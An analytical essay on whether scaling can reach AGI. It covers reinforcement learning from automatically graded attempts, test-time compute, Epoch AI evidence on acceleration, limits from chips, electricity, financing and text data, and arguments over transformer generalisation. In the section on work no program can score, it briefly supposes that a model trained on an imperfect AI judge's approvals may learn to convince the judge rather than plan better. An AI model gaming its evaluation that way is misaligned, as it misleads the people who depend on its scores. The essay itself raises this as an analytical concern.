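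Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. That is probably right, but o3 also came out eleven months after GPT-4o and writes far more before it answers, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Some developers of open-weight models have released two versions built on the same base model, one of which reasons at length, and these allow a cleaner comparison. The scores below come from Epoch AI.

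| Developer | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3: 133.1 | R1: 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025): 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025): 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2: 140.6 | Kimi K2 Thinking: 146.1 | 5.5 |

The margins of error do not overlap in any of the three pairs, so the gains are real. But they are only about a third of the 18-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 on Epoch's own index. They are smaller partly because developers also use some reinforcement learning on the versions without long reasoning. The rest of the difference suggests that developers get better with practice at turning a base model into a reasoning model, as OpenAI did between o1 and o3.

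### How a model learns from a score

OpenAI has not published how it trained these models. The AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* guesses that the company combined reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems with fine-tuning on high-quality data. The general method of learning from graded problems is public.

1. The developer picks a task with an automatic check, such as a programming problem with a set of tests.
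2. The model writes eight attempts. They differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
3. A program runs the tests and gives each attempt 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Suppose two attempts pass, so the average score is 0.25.
4. The training procedure subtracts the average from each score, which leaves +0.75 for the two that passed and −0.25 for the six that failed.
5. It then adjusts the weights so that the tokens in passing attempts become more likely and those in failing attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

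The developer repeats this over many problems and never has to show the model a correct solution. If attempts in which the model checks its result pass more often, the model will learn to check more often. The same goes for abandoning a bad line of reasoning and starting over. Longer reasoning is therefore partly a result of the training itself.

The method extracts little information from each attempt. A program may contain thousands of tokens, but the only feedback is whether it passed, so a pointless detour in a successful attempt is reinforced as much as the key idea. When all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. For a model that solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. This is 57% when p is 10%, 8% when p is 1%, and less than 0.1% when p is one in ten thousand. Developers therefore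 need problems that the model can sometimes solve, and harder ones as it improves.

### Spending more compute on each question

An operator can use more inference compute to get better answers in two ways. The model can reason for longer, which lets it write down intermediate results and build on them, or it can make separate attempts, which give it more chances to be right. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of being right, ten attempts will include at least one right answer 89% of the time.

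The user then needs a way to pick out the right answer. Good tests make a correct program easy to identify, so the user gets nearly the full 89%. Without tests, the user can take the most common answer, but this works only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If 20% of attempts give the right answer and 30% share the same mistake, making more attempts increases the chance that the most common answer is the mistake.

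*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents respond to both kinds of extra compute. The researchers drew 496 long tasks from seven benchmarks in search, coding, reasoning and tool use. To test longer work, they set increasingly large budgets for the text an agent accumulates. When an agent tried to finish early, they replaced its final step with an instruction to carry on.

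As the budget grew, accuracy usually rose at first and then levelled off or fell, though for some agents it fluctuated or fell from the start. Agents failed some tasks at large budgets that they had solved at small ones. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the accumulated history interfering with the agent's reasoning and partly to chance, since every run started afresh. When agents made more separate attempts at a task, the chance that at least one was right kept rising, but the agents often failed to choose that attempt.

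Ability plateaued as inference compute grew with the model held fixed, so the result does not show that better-trained models would level off at the same point. The experiment also forced agents to continue after they would have stopped, which few users would do, and its models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. Still, the result is good evidence that a developer can't make a weak agent strong just by letting it run, and that the ability to use a long session has to come from training.

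### The speed-up of 2024

Progress on Epoch AI's index sped up when companies adopted reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, as we would expect if these methods matter as much as the comparison with o3 suggests. The best score among models without long reasoning rose by about 6 points a year, while the best score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since the first ones appeared in September 2024.

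Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the apparent speed-up depended on the choice of index or curve. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, to the early part of four measures of progress, then checked how well each curve predicted the following six months. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts on three measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon (the length of task a model can complete) and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep as the other. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the analysis supports a speed-up but doesn't establish its shape.

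The fourth measure, from WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. In this benchmark, models write machine-learning code with only five chances to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained for those conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change might not show up in the data. A computer can score WeirdML as easily as the other coding tests. If Epoch's explanation is right, then, an easily scored task is not enough for progress to speed up, and developers must also train on something close to it.

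The timing can't separate reinforcement learning from longer reasoning, since companies increased both within a few months. The estimate by Ivanov of how fast open-weight models improve at a fixed loss does separate pretraining from everything else. It comes from an equation of the form

ECI = c + g × (base-model loss) + h × (release date)

which he fitted to his 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026. The coefficient h captures whatever improved apart from prediction. His figure of 6.9 points a year has a 95% range of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight score rose by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, and 6.9 is 52% of that, with a range of 35% to 75%.

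The 6.9 points include gains from longer reasoning and from training on the outputs of stronger models, as well as from reinforcement learning. But the estimate leaves out the one-time jump from adopting long reasoning, because every model in the sample already used it. If the figure still held after pretraining stopped improving, models would gain about as many points a year as the frontier did before reasoning models. Ivanov doubts it would hold exactly, because companies would then put all their effort into the remaining methods.

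### New abilities, or old ones made reliable

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce occasionally, its gains will end once the model reliably solves every problem its base model could sometimes solve. Further progress would then have to come from pretraining. If reinforcement learning creates new abilities, it does not have this limit.

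*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, across several model families and training algorithms, on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. It measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models scored higher with a large number of attempts.

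A hypothetical example with two problems shows how both results can hold. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. Training raises A to 95% but lowers B to zero, because the model learns to use approaches that work on A and no longer tries the unusual one that B needs. With one attempt per problem, the base model's average success rate is 16% and the trained model's is 47.5%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model still solves only A.

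Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already assigned reasonable probability to the reasoning that the trained models used. They conclude that the trained models' abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". Distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written solutions, did add new patterns of reasoning. So the smaller model had the capacity to learn those patterns but never produced them by itself.

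Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses have a 63% chance of including it. Guessing is a less plausible explanation for the coding results, since a random program won't pass a good set of tests.

The 2026 paper *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* takes the opposite position. It proposes a curriculum, which addresses a weakness of the basic method. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts will almost never produce a success to learn from. If it first practises on easier versions, or starts from a partly finished solution, its chance of solving the full problem may rise to one in a hundred, and ordinary training can then improve it further. Repeating this process could take the model far beyond the base model's abilities,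 even though each stage only strengthens something the model could already do at that point. The ceiling that Yue and colleagues found would then be a limit of a particular training method.

For long tasks, whether training creates an ability or brings out an existing one matters less than it seems to. If a base model gets each step of a 20-step job right half the time, it will complete the job about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will complete the job in 36% of attempts. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but it could not do the whole job in any practical sense.

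The experiments from April 2025 therefore give good reason to think that reinforcement learning, as researchers then applied it to short problems, mostly made existing abilities reliable, but they are weak evidence of a permanent limit. The mathematical proofs of 2026 would be a harder test of that limit. If the base models behind them could not have found the proofs in any feasible number of attempts, then being "bounded by the base model" puts little practical limit on what training can reach.

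### What the gains cost

Toby Ord has argued that progress of this kind costs too much to continue. A company pays for pretraining once and spreads the cost over all its users, but it pays for long reasoning every time somebody asks a question. If a model does better only because it writes ten times as much, each answer costs about ten times as much, and the next improvement of the same size may multiply the cost by ten again.

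Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes that unsustainable growth in inference spending explains most of the recent gains. A comment on the post suggests checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete.

Suppose a model can do an hour of a programmer's work for $1. If the length of the tasks models can do doubles every six months and the cost per task doubles every three months, then in two years the tasks will be 16 times longer and cost 256 times as much. An hour's worth of work will then cost $16, which is still cheap. After four years it will cost $256, and most employers would rather hire the programmer. But if length and cost double at the same rate, an hour's worth of work will always cost $1, even though the cost per task grows exponentially. A rising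 cost per task is therefore not an objection in itself. Ord's argument holds only if the cost per task rises faster than the amount of work in each task.

Falling prices also weaken Ord's argument. If the cost of a fixed AI job falls by a factor of four each year, as Genewein and colleagues assume, reasoning that is ten times too expensive today becomes affordable in about 20 months. Long reasoning would then be a way to get some results early at a high price. Ord's argument is stronger against the idea that inference compute can keep growing tenfold every year, because falling prices alone could not offset that growth.

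Reinforcement learning can be scaled up very quickly while it uses a small share of training compute. Suppose a company uses 1% as much compute on it as on pretraining. Increasing that tenfold raises total training compute by only 9%. Another tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, and a third multiplies it by five and a half. Once reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as pretraining, it can grow only as fast as the company's total compute budget, unless the methods improve.

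The index shows no slowdown so far. The best reasoning models gained 18 points between September 2024 and December 2025 and another 7 by June 2026, or about 15 points a year in both periods. But the sources of those gains may have changed. The prediction loss of OpenAI's models fell much faster in 2026 than before, so better prediction probably contributed more of that year's gain. If so, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning contributed less, since the total rose at the same pace. Fitting Ivanov's equation to closed models separately for 2025 and 2026 could test this, but outsiders would need the losses of several companies' models on the same text.

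### Work that no program can score

Both reinforcement learning and repeated sampling depend on recognizing a good result. A computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds, and can do so thousands of times. Nobody can check a plan to reorganize a hospital this way, because the result may take years to appear, it depends on much besides the plan, and the hospital can't try several versions and keep the best.

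Developers can have another model judge such work, but the judge's mistakes change what the training rewards. Suppose 10% of a model's plans are good, and the judge approves 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad. Out of 1,000 plans, it approves 90 good ones and 180 bad ones, so two thirds of the rewarded plans are bad. Training on these scores still helps at first, because a good plan is more likely to be approved than a bad one. But it also strengthens whatever made the 180 bad plans convincing, and learning to convince the judge may be easier than learning to plan better.

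Epoch AI warns that the three measures on which it found a speed-up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, which companies chose to improve and computers can score. Progress on other work may have been slower, and the usual indices would not show it because benchmark makers also prefer questions with checkable answers.

Some of what a model learns from checkable tasks should carry over to other work. Looking for errors, keeping useful notes and dropping a failed approach help with a legal brief as much as with a program. A computer can also score parts of many jobs, for example by checking that the cases cited in a brief exist or that a budget adds up. It is unclear how much of the improvement in scored work also appears in unscored work. Outsiders can't measure this well because companies don't disclose which tasks they trained on. What looks like transfer may come from training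 on a similar task.

The indirect evidence suggests that transfer is partial. Scores on WeirdML, for example, kept rising at their old pace. Li and colleagues also gave agents the same tasks in two settings, one built for each benchmark and one that offered the tools for every kind of task at once. In the second setting, GPT-5's average fell from 60.9 to 47.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on a reasoning benchmark fell from 61.3 to 24.0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 7% on average, so a large drop isn't inevitable. Still, if a longer list of tools can more than halve a model's score on questions with checkable answers, a high score on those questions is a poor guide to how the model would handle a job with unclear goals.

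## How much further compute, data and power can grow

Pretraining, reinforcement learning and long reasoning all use compute, so scaling any of them takes chips, electricity and money. Pretraining also needs text. If one of these inputs ran short, nobody could supply the next tenfold increase, and progress could stop before AGI even if the scaling law still held.

### The 2024 projection and what companies built

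In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* projected that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations would be feasible by 2030. That would exceed GPT-4's training compute by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Epoch AI expected electricity to become the limit first, followed by chip manufacturing. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI thought a single site could supply a run with 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) by 2030, and a run spread across many sites could draw 2 to 45 GW.

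Construction has kept up with that projection. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Indiana site that Amazon runs for Anthropic as the largest in November 2026, at about 1.04 GW, compared with the roughly 0.8 GW that the city of San Diego draws on average. Computing power has grown faster than electrical power because newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that xAI's Colossus 2 would have the computing power of 1.4 million H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) in 2026, while the leading sites of mid-2024 had 100,000.

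An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. A site with 1.4 million of them, running at 30% of peak speed for 100 days, would complete about 3.6 × 10²⁷ calculations, or about 1/55 of the projected run. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace continues, by spring 2030 a single site could complete the projected run in 100 days.

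Known training runs have grown much less than the sites. The largest one Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, but Epoch has only limited data on closed models released since early 2025. Companies have used much of the new capacity to serve customers, run experiments and generate training data. The 2024 projection of what would be feasible has held up so far, but it is a poor guide to how large a run anyone will choose to do.

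### Chips

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, which is possible only because the company has been taking a larger share of the world's supply.

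OpenAI and Anthropic cannot keep expanding their compute faster than the world's total for long. Together they had 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share will rise from 20% to about 80% within five years. If the world's compute grows only 2.5 times a year, in line with recent chip sales, they will reach 80% by the end of 2028. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production.

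Chip production is slow to expand. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates that a company needs about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips, one to two years to build a data center that holds more, and four to five years to build a new chip factory. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of waiting, during which investors can't see whether the last increase paid off. Epoch AI therefore moved its forecast for a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035.

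The slowdown had not begun by late 2026. The 2025 estimate assumed that OpenAI's stock of compute, measured in dollars, was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimated that compute spending was growing by a factor of three a year at OpenAI and four at Anthropic. This suggests that 2035 is too late a date, but it doesn't refute the argument about lead times, since neither company has yet needed chip factories built for it alone.

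### Electricity

AI data centers worldwide could draw about 30 GW at the end of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. That is only about 5% of the average load on the US grid (Epoch AI, 2025), so the country is not close to running out of electricity for AI. The harder problem is delivering several gigawatts to one place on schedule.

The power draw of the largest data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If this continued, the largest would draw about 3.6 GW by the spring of 2028. The largest that Epoch AI knows of for that date is Microsoft's in Wisconsin, at 2.3 GW, so known projects fall short of the trend. However, Epoch AI counts only projects already under construction, and a fast builder could still add a larger one by then.

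In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimated that the largest training runs would need about 10 GW by 2030 if they kept growing at their current rate. No known site comes near that, so a company would have to link several. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

Local opposition could also delay construction. On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states. A developer that loses in one town can build in another, so these votes are more likely to delay companies than to stop them, but delays matter a lot when growth depends on doubling every ten months.

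### Money

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to invest $720 to $740 billion for the full year. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, so construction rather than money was the limit in this case.

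Large cloud companies can no longer pay for much more growth out of income. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at five of them was on course to exceed their cash from operations within months. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card for the AI* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year.

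Further growth therefore depends on borrowing, and lenders have been willing to lend. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt for chips and data centers that Anthropic will use, under a plan Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, agreed to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but demanded 8.5% on a further $4.5 billion without that protection, which would be repaid last.

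Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which seems right for the next year or two. But the guarantors, Broadcom and Google, which backs the leases on the buildings, both earn money from the AI boom. If demand for AI fell short of expectations, the borrower and its guarantors would get into financial trouble together, and lenders would probably withdraw from the whole industry at once.

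Money becomes a clearer limit later in the decade. Worldwide investment in AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can't take a larger share of the chips, investment would have to more than double every year for their compute to quadruple every year. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030, about 7% of today's world output.

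### Human-written text

Epoch AI estimates that there are between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens of public human-written text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that web text grows by only about 3% a year, while pretraining compute has been growing fourfold a year.

Epoch AI thinks that training runs could use up the stock of public text before 2030. At the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per weight, training on D tokens takes about 0.3 × D² calculations. A run with as much compute as Grok 4's would use about 41 trillion tokens at that ratio, and the 2030 run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations would use about 820 trillion. Developers often use more tokens per weight, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. At 100 tokens per weight, the 2030 run would need about 1,800 trillion tokens, which is more than all public text.

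Developers can train on the same text more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarizes a 2023 result that up to four passes are nearly as good as new text, after which the gains shrink quickly. With four passes, the 2030 run would need about 205 trillion unique tokens instead of 820 trillion.

Larger models may benefit less from repetition. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 million to 600 million weights on repeated text and worked out how much new text would have lowered the loss equally. Their formula is

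effective data = D × [1 + R × (1 − e^(−r/R))]

D is the amount of original text and r is the number of extra passes over it. However often the model rereads the text, the repeats are never worth more than R times D of new text. With their constants and 20 tokens per weight, R is about 4 for a model of 600 million weights, 2 for one of 3 billion, and 0.5 for one of 100 billion. If that holds, a model of 100 billion weights would gain no more from endless rereading than from 50% more new text. But 100 billion weights is far outside the range they tested, and small errors in the constants would change this estimate a lot.

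Kim and colleagues got more out of a fixed 200 million tokens of text by changing the training method, with no limit on compute. Under ordinary training, loss began to rise after too many passes over the text because the models were memorizing it. Penalizing large weights up to 30 times as heavily as usual prevented this. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped further. They estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well.

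Training sets have been growing by a factor of 2.7 a year, so a fivefold saving would delay a data shortage by about 20 months. Kim and colleagues predict that the saving persists with larger amounts of text, though frontier models train on over 100,000 times more text than these experiments used. Selecting text carefully also helps. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which repeated training on filtered text beat training on the unfiltered collection, which was ten times larger.

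### Text that machines write

A model can also train on synthetic data, meaning text that a model wrote. The best-known warning against this is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), in which Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a model on the previous one's output. Quality fell over the generations, and rare content disappeared first. Sampling explains much of this. If one sentence in 10,000 mentions some fact, a sample of 10,000 sentences has a 37% chance of leaving it out, and a model trained only on that sample can't pass the fact on.

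Developers add synthetic text to human text rather than replacing it, and *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that this prevents collapse. Leading companies probably already use a great deal of synthetic data, and their models kept improving in 2026. Careless training could still cause collapse, but there is little sign of it in frontier models.

It is less certain that synthetic text can replace human text. Qin and colleagues cite a controlled study in which models trained on a mixture with about 30% rephrased text learned 5 to 10 times faster. In their own experiments, rephrasing helped small models most, and they project no benefit for models with 7 billion weights or more. The model that rephrased their text had only 1.7 billion weights, so it could reword a document but add little information. A stronger model could add missing steps and explanations, but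 the developer of the world's best model has no stronger one to use.

New information must then come from outside the model. Reinforcement learning supplies some when a program checks the model's attempts. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems and answers to train its R1 model, which generated trillions of tokens in the process. A shortage of human text is therefore unlikely to stop progress in programming and mathematics. It matters more for work that no program can score, because human writing is still the main record of how to do that work well. Images, audio and video might enlarge the stock of training data tenfold or more, but only if models learn as much from them as from text.

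### Better algorithms as extra compute

A new training method that reaches the same loss with a third of the compute helps a developer as much as tripling its number of chips. Researchers therefore multiply hardware by algorithmic efficiency to measure effective compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, investment by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Together, these increase effective compute about 11-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues also cite a more recent estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows 6-fold a year.

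On these figures, the amount of hardware grows by a factor of 3.75 a year, doubling about every six months. The table shows what happens if growth slows so that doubling takes a year.

| Scenario | Hardware, per year | Efficiency, per year | Effective compute, per year | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present trend | 3.75× | 3× | 11.3× | 2.9 years |
| Hardware growth halves | 1.94× | 3× | 5.8× | 3.9 years |
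| Hardware growth halves, higher efficiency estimate | 1.94× | 6× | 11.6× | 2.8 years |
| Hardware and efficiency growth both halve | 1.94× | 1.73× | 3.4× | 5.7 years |

Halving hardware growth delays a thousandfold increase by only about a year if efficiency keeps tripling each year. If the higher estimate is right, effective compute would still grow as fast as in the first row. The greater danger is that efficiency gains slow down too, because researchers find better methods by running experiments. Epoch AI expects discoveries to become harder when compute for experiments grows more slowly. Gains in compute efficiency also don't relieve a data shortage if training still needs just as many tokens.

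### When growth could slow

Leading developers' compute will probably keep growing at its present pace until sometime between 2028 and 2031, then grow more slowly. The earlier date is consistent with the power capacity of sites now under construction and a world chip supply that grows 2.5-fold each year. The later date requires chip production to triple annually and investors to keep doubling their spending. A loss of confidence among lenders could bring the slowdown forward to 2027. Progress would continue after the slowdown because, according to Epoch AI, companies with flat budgets would keep adding chips for years.

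Scaling will have sufficed by then only if the remaining growth is enough to produce AGI. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, developers will have about 10 times as much by the start of 2028 and 10,000 times as much by the start of 2031. If each tenfold increase removes about a third of the remaining gap between a model's loss and its floor, they would close about a third of today's gap by the start of 2028 and about 80% by the start of 2031.

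AI that falls short of AGI could also extend the period of rapid growth by earning enough to pay for it. Epoch AI estimates that doubling output in half of all tasks that people can do remotely would raise GDP by 6% to 10%. That gain would roughly equal the $8 trillion investment that continued doubling would require in 2030, but developers would have to collect nearly all of it. After one or two more doublings, the required investment would exceed the gain. To keep up the pace after that, AI would have to take over much more of the work, or improve training methods so quickly that developers no longer needed the extra hardware.

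## Whether transformers can go beyond what they were trained on

More compute and data would be of limited use if a transformer could only rearrange what people had already written. On this view, a model answers a new question by blending the answers to similar questions in its training data, which is called interpolation. A larger model trained on more text has more answers to blend, so it makes fewer mistakes on familiar questions. But it would still fail when the right answer differs from the answers to similar-looking questions, so scaling couldn't remove the limits set by its training data.

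Rearrangement by itself is hardly a limit, since every English novel rearranges the same 26 letters and every formal proof rearranges a short list of permitted steps. A model that could combine those steps in any order could write any proof. The argument for a ceiling therefore depends on the narrower claim that similarity to training examples determines a model's answers.

### Gary Marcus's case against scaling alone

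Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, is the best-known critic of scaling. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) restated an argument he first published in 2022. He argued that scale predictably improves the prediction of words, which he thinks is different from comprehension. He also pointed out that scaling laws are only observations and may stop holding. In another early essay, he warned that some important tasks might not improve with scale at all. A possible example is understanding implied meanings, such as recognizing that "I wore gloves" means no in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?" The best model on a test of this ability scored 80.6%, and size made little difference for most models.

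Marcus's clearest example is multiplication, which follows a rule that works for all numbers. *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) discusses a model with 2 billion weights that still got many large products wrong after training on 50 million arithmetic records. Marcus concluded that the model was only approximating multiplication, because a system that had learned the rule would not need millions of examples and would not fail on longer numbers.

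Marcus says that scaling may be part of the solution but that a trustworthy system will probably need new ideas. He doesn't say that AGI is impossible. Most of his argument concerns "current approaches" in the narrow sense. He extends it to long reasoning by observing that companies mostly demonstrate such reasoning on mathematics and coding, where they can generate large amounts of verified data.

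The multiplication example is weaker than it looks. Most people can't multiply two five-digit numbers in their heads either, although they know the rule. They need paper because the method has many steps and each one uses the result of the one before.

### What written steps add

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each doing many calculations in parallel. A model with 100 layers does 100 rounds of work before it produces its next token, whether the question has ten words or ten thousand. Some problems need more rounds as they get longer, so a model that answers them without writing out intermediate steps must fail once they are long enough.

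A fixed-depth transformer that answers immediately can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰. *Let Me Think!* (2025) defines this class using circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates (a majority gate outputs 1 if most of its inputs are 1). These circuits have a fixed depth, and their width can grow only polynomially with the length of the input. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no circuits of this kind can take a list of direct rail links and determine, for every network, whether a passenger can get from one station to another.

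A model that writes intermediate steps can solve the problem easily. It writes down the starting station, then keeps adding stations one link away from any already on its list until there are none left to add. With 1,000 stations, it makes at most 999 additions. Each new token takes another pass through all the layers, so the model does more sequential computation the more it writes.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a given number of steps adds to what a transformer can compute, in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. The table combines their results with a result for unlimited steps from the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). Here n is the length of the input.

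| Written steps | What an idealized transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only functions in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that a computer can solve with very little memory |
| About n | Every pattern that a machine with fixed memory can recognize, and some harder problems |
| A polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can compute |

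*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that with T written steps, a transformer can express any function that a circuit of size T computes.

These theorems refute the claim that the transformer design itself rules out general computation, but they don't show that any trained model has general abilities. They prove that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a proof that transformers can't compute something also applies to trained models, while a proof that they can does not guarantee that a model will learn to. The constructions in the proofs also never make mistakes, unlike trained models, and a polynomial number of steps can still be too much text to generate in practice.

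### A rule missing from the training data

Experiments are needed to determine whether training can teach a transformer a rule that gives correct answers where similarity to the training examples would not. This is hard to test in a large language model because its training data may always contain something similar to the test. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, avoided this problem by training a tiny two-layer transformer on a task in which interpolation provably gives the wrong answer.

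The model's input was a row of 101 cells, each containing 0 or 1. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbors contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. A cell and its neighbors can form eight patterns, and Gray withheld one of them. Training did not score the model's predictions wherever that pattern occurred, so the model never received the right answer for it.

Suppose the withheld pattern is 101. It contains two 1s, so its correct output is 0. The three patterns that differ from it in one cell, 001, 111 and 100, all have output 1, so a method that copies the nearest example gets it wrong. A majority vote of the seven other patterns also gets it wrong, because four have output 1 and three have output 0. Giving closer patterns more weight does not help, because the three with output 0 are not the nearest neighbors of 101.

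The data still contained indirect evidence about the unscored cells. Gray had the model predict four steps in a row, using each prediction as input to the next. An error at an unscored cell therefore caused errors at nearby scored cells one step later. In principle, two steps are enough to work out every hidden value by algebra.

After 50 passes through the training data, 8 of 80 runs had recovered the missing entry. Gray then trained for 220 passes on the patterns that had failed at first, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. The best models reached 100% accuracy on the withheld pattern, and an analysis of two of them confirmed they were computing the odd-or-even rule. Standard interpolation methods scored 0%. With a more complicated rule that had 32 patterns, 8 of them withheld, all ten runs succeeded and average accuracy was 96.7%. When the model predicted only one step ahead, accuracy on that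 rule fell to 63.1%, about the same as always guessing the most common hidden output.

A second experiment used ordinary next-token training. The model had to identify which two operations connected a set of small integers and write out the calculation. Each training run left out one of the 49 possible pairs of operations. On four left-out pairs that Gray examined closely, the model scored between 28% and 73%, while nearest-neighbor prediction scored zero. This is weaker evidence against Marcus, because both operations had appeared in other pairs during training and the model only had to combine them.

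The first experiment refutes the claim that transformers can only interpolate, but the model did not go beyond the information in its data. It inferred a rule from the rule's consequences, as a physicist might infer a law from measurements. Gray acknowledges that the models were tiny, the tasks were artificial, some runs failed, and the experiment does not show that language models learn this way in practice or that scaling will continue to work. The method that succeeded on the withheld pattern also passed probabilities from step to step, which ordinary pretraining on text does not do.

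Gray noticed that accuracy on the withheld pattern stayed near zero until the model was right on about 85% of scored cells, then rose sharply. If language models behave similarly, they might start to discover rules in a field only after they become competent in it, and steady scaling would produce sudden new abilities. Two small experiments are weak evidence for this hypothesis about language models.

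### A ceiling set by missing information

A different argument for a ceiling allows that models can learn any rule and asks whether they have enough information to apply it. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines the reliability ceiling of a task as

R* = 1 − H(Y|X)/H(Y)

X is the model's input, and Y is the correct output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits, and H(Y|X) is how many bits of it remain once X is known.

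Suppose a clerk sends letters to eight departments in equal numbers, so the uncertainty about where a letter goes is 3 bits before anyone reads it. If the text always narrows the choice to two equally likely departments, reading it removes 2 of the 3 bits, and the ceiling is 2/3. A model that sees only the letter can choose correctly at most half the time, however large it is. Giving the model the customer's file raises the ceiling to 1 if the deciding fact is there, but no file will help if the choice depends on somebody's taste.

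Majumdar sorts tasks by how fully the available information determines the correct output. Formal proofs and well-specified programs have a ceiling of 1, because the problem statement fully determines whether they are correct. Medical diagnosis has a lower ceiling, which more tests can raise. The ceiling for creative writing and open-ended advice always stays below 1, because people have no fixed standard for the right output. In his derivation of the scaling law, the floor E comes from this missing information.

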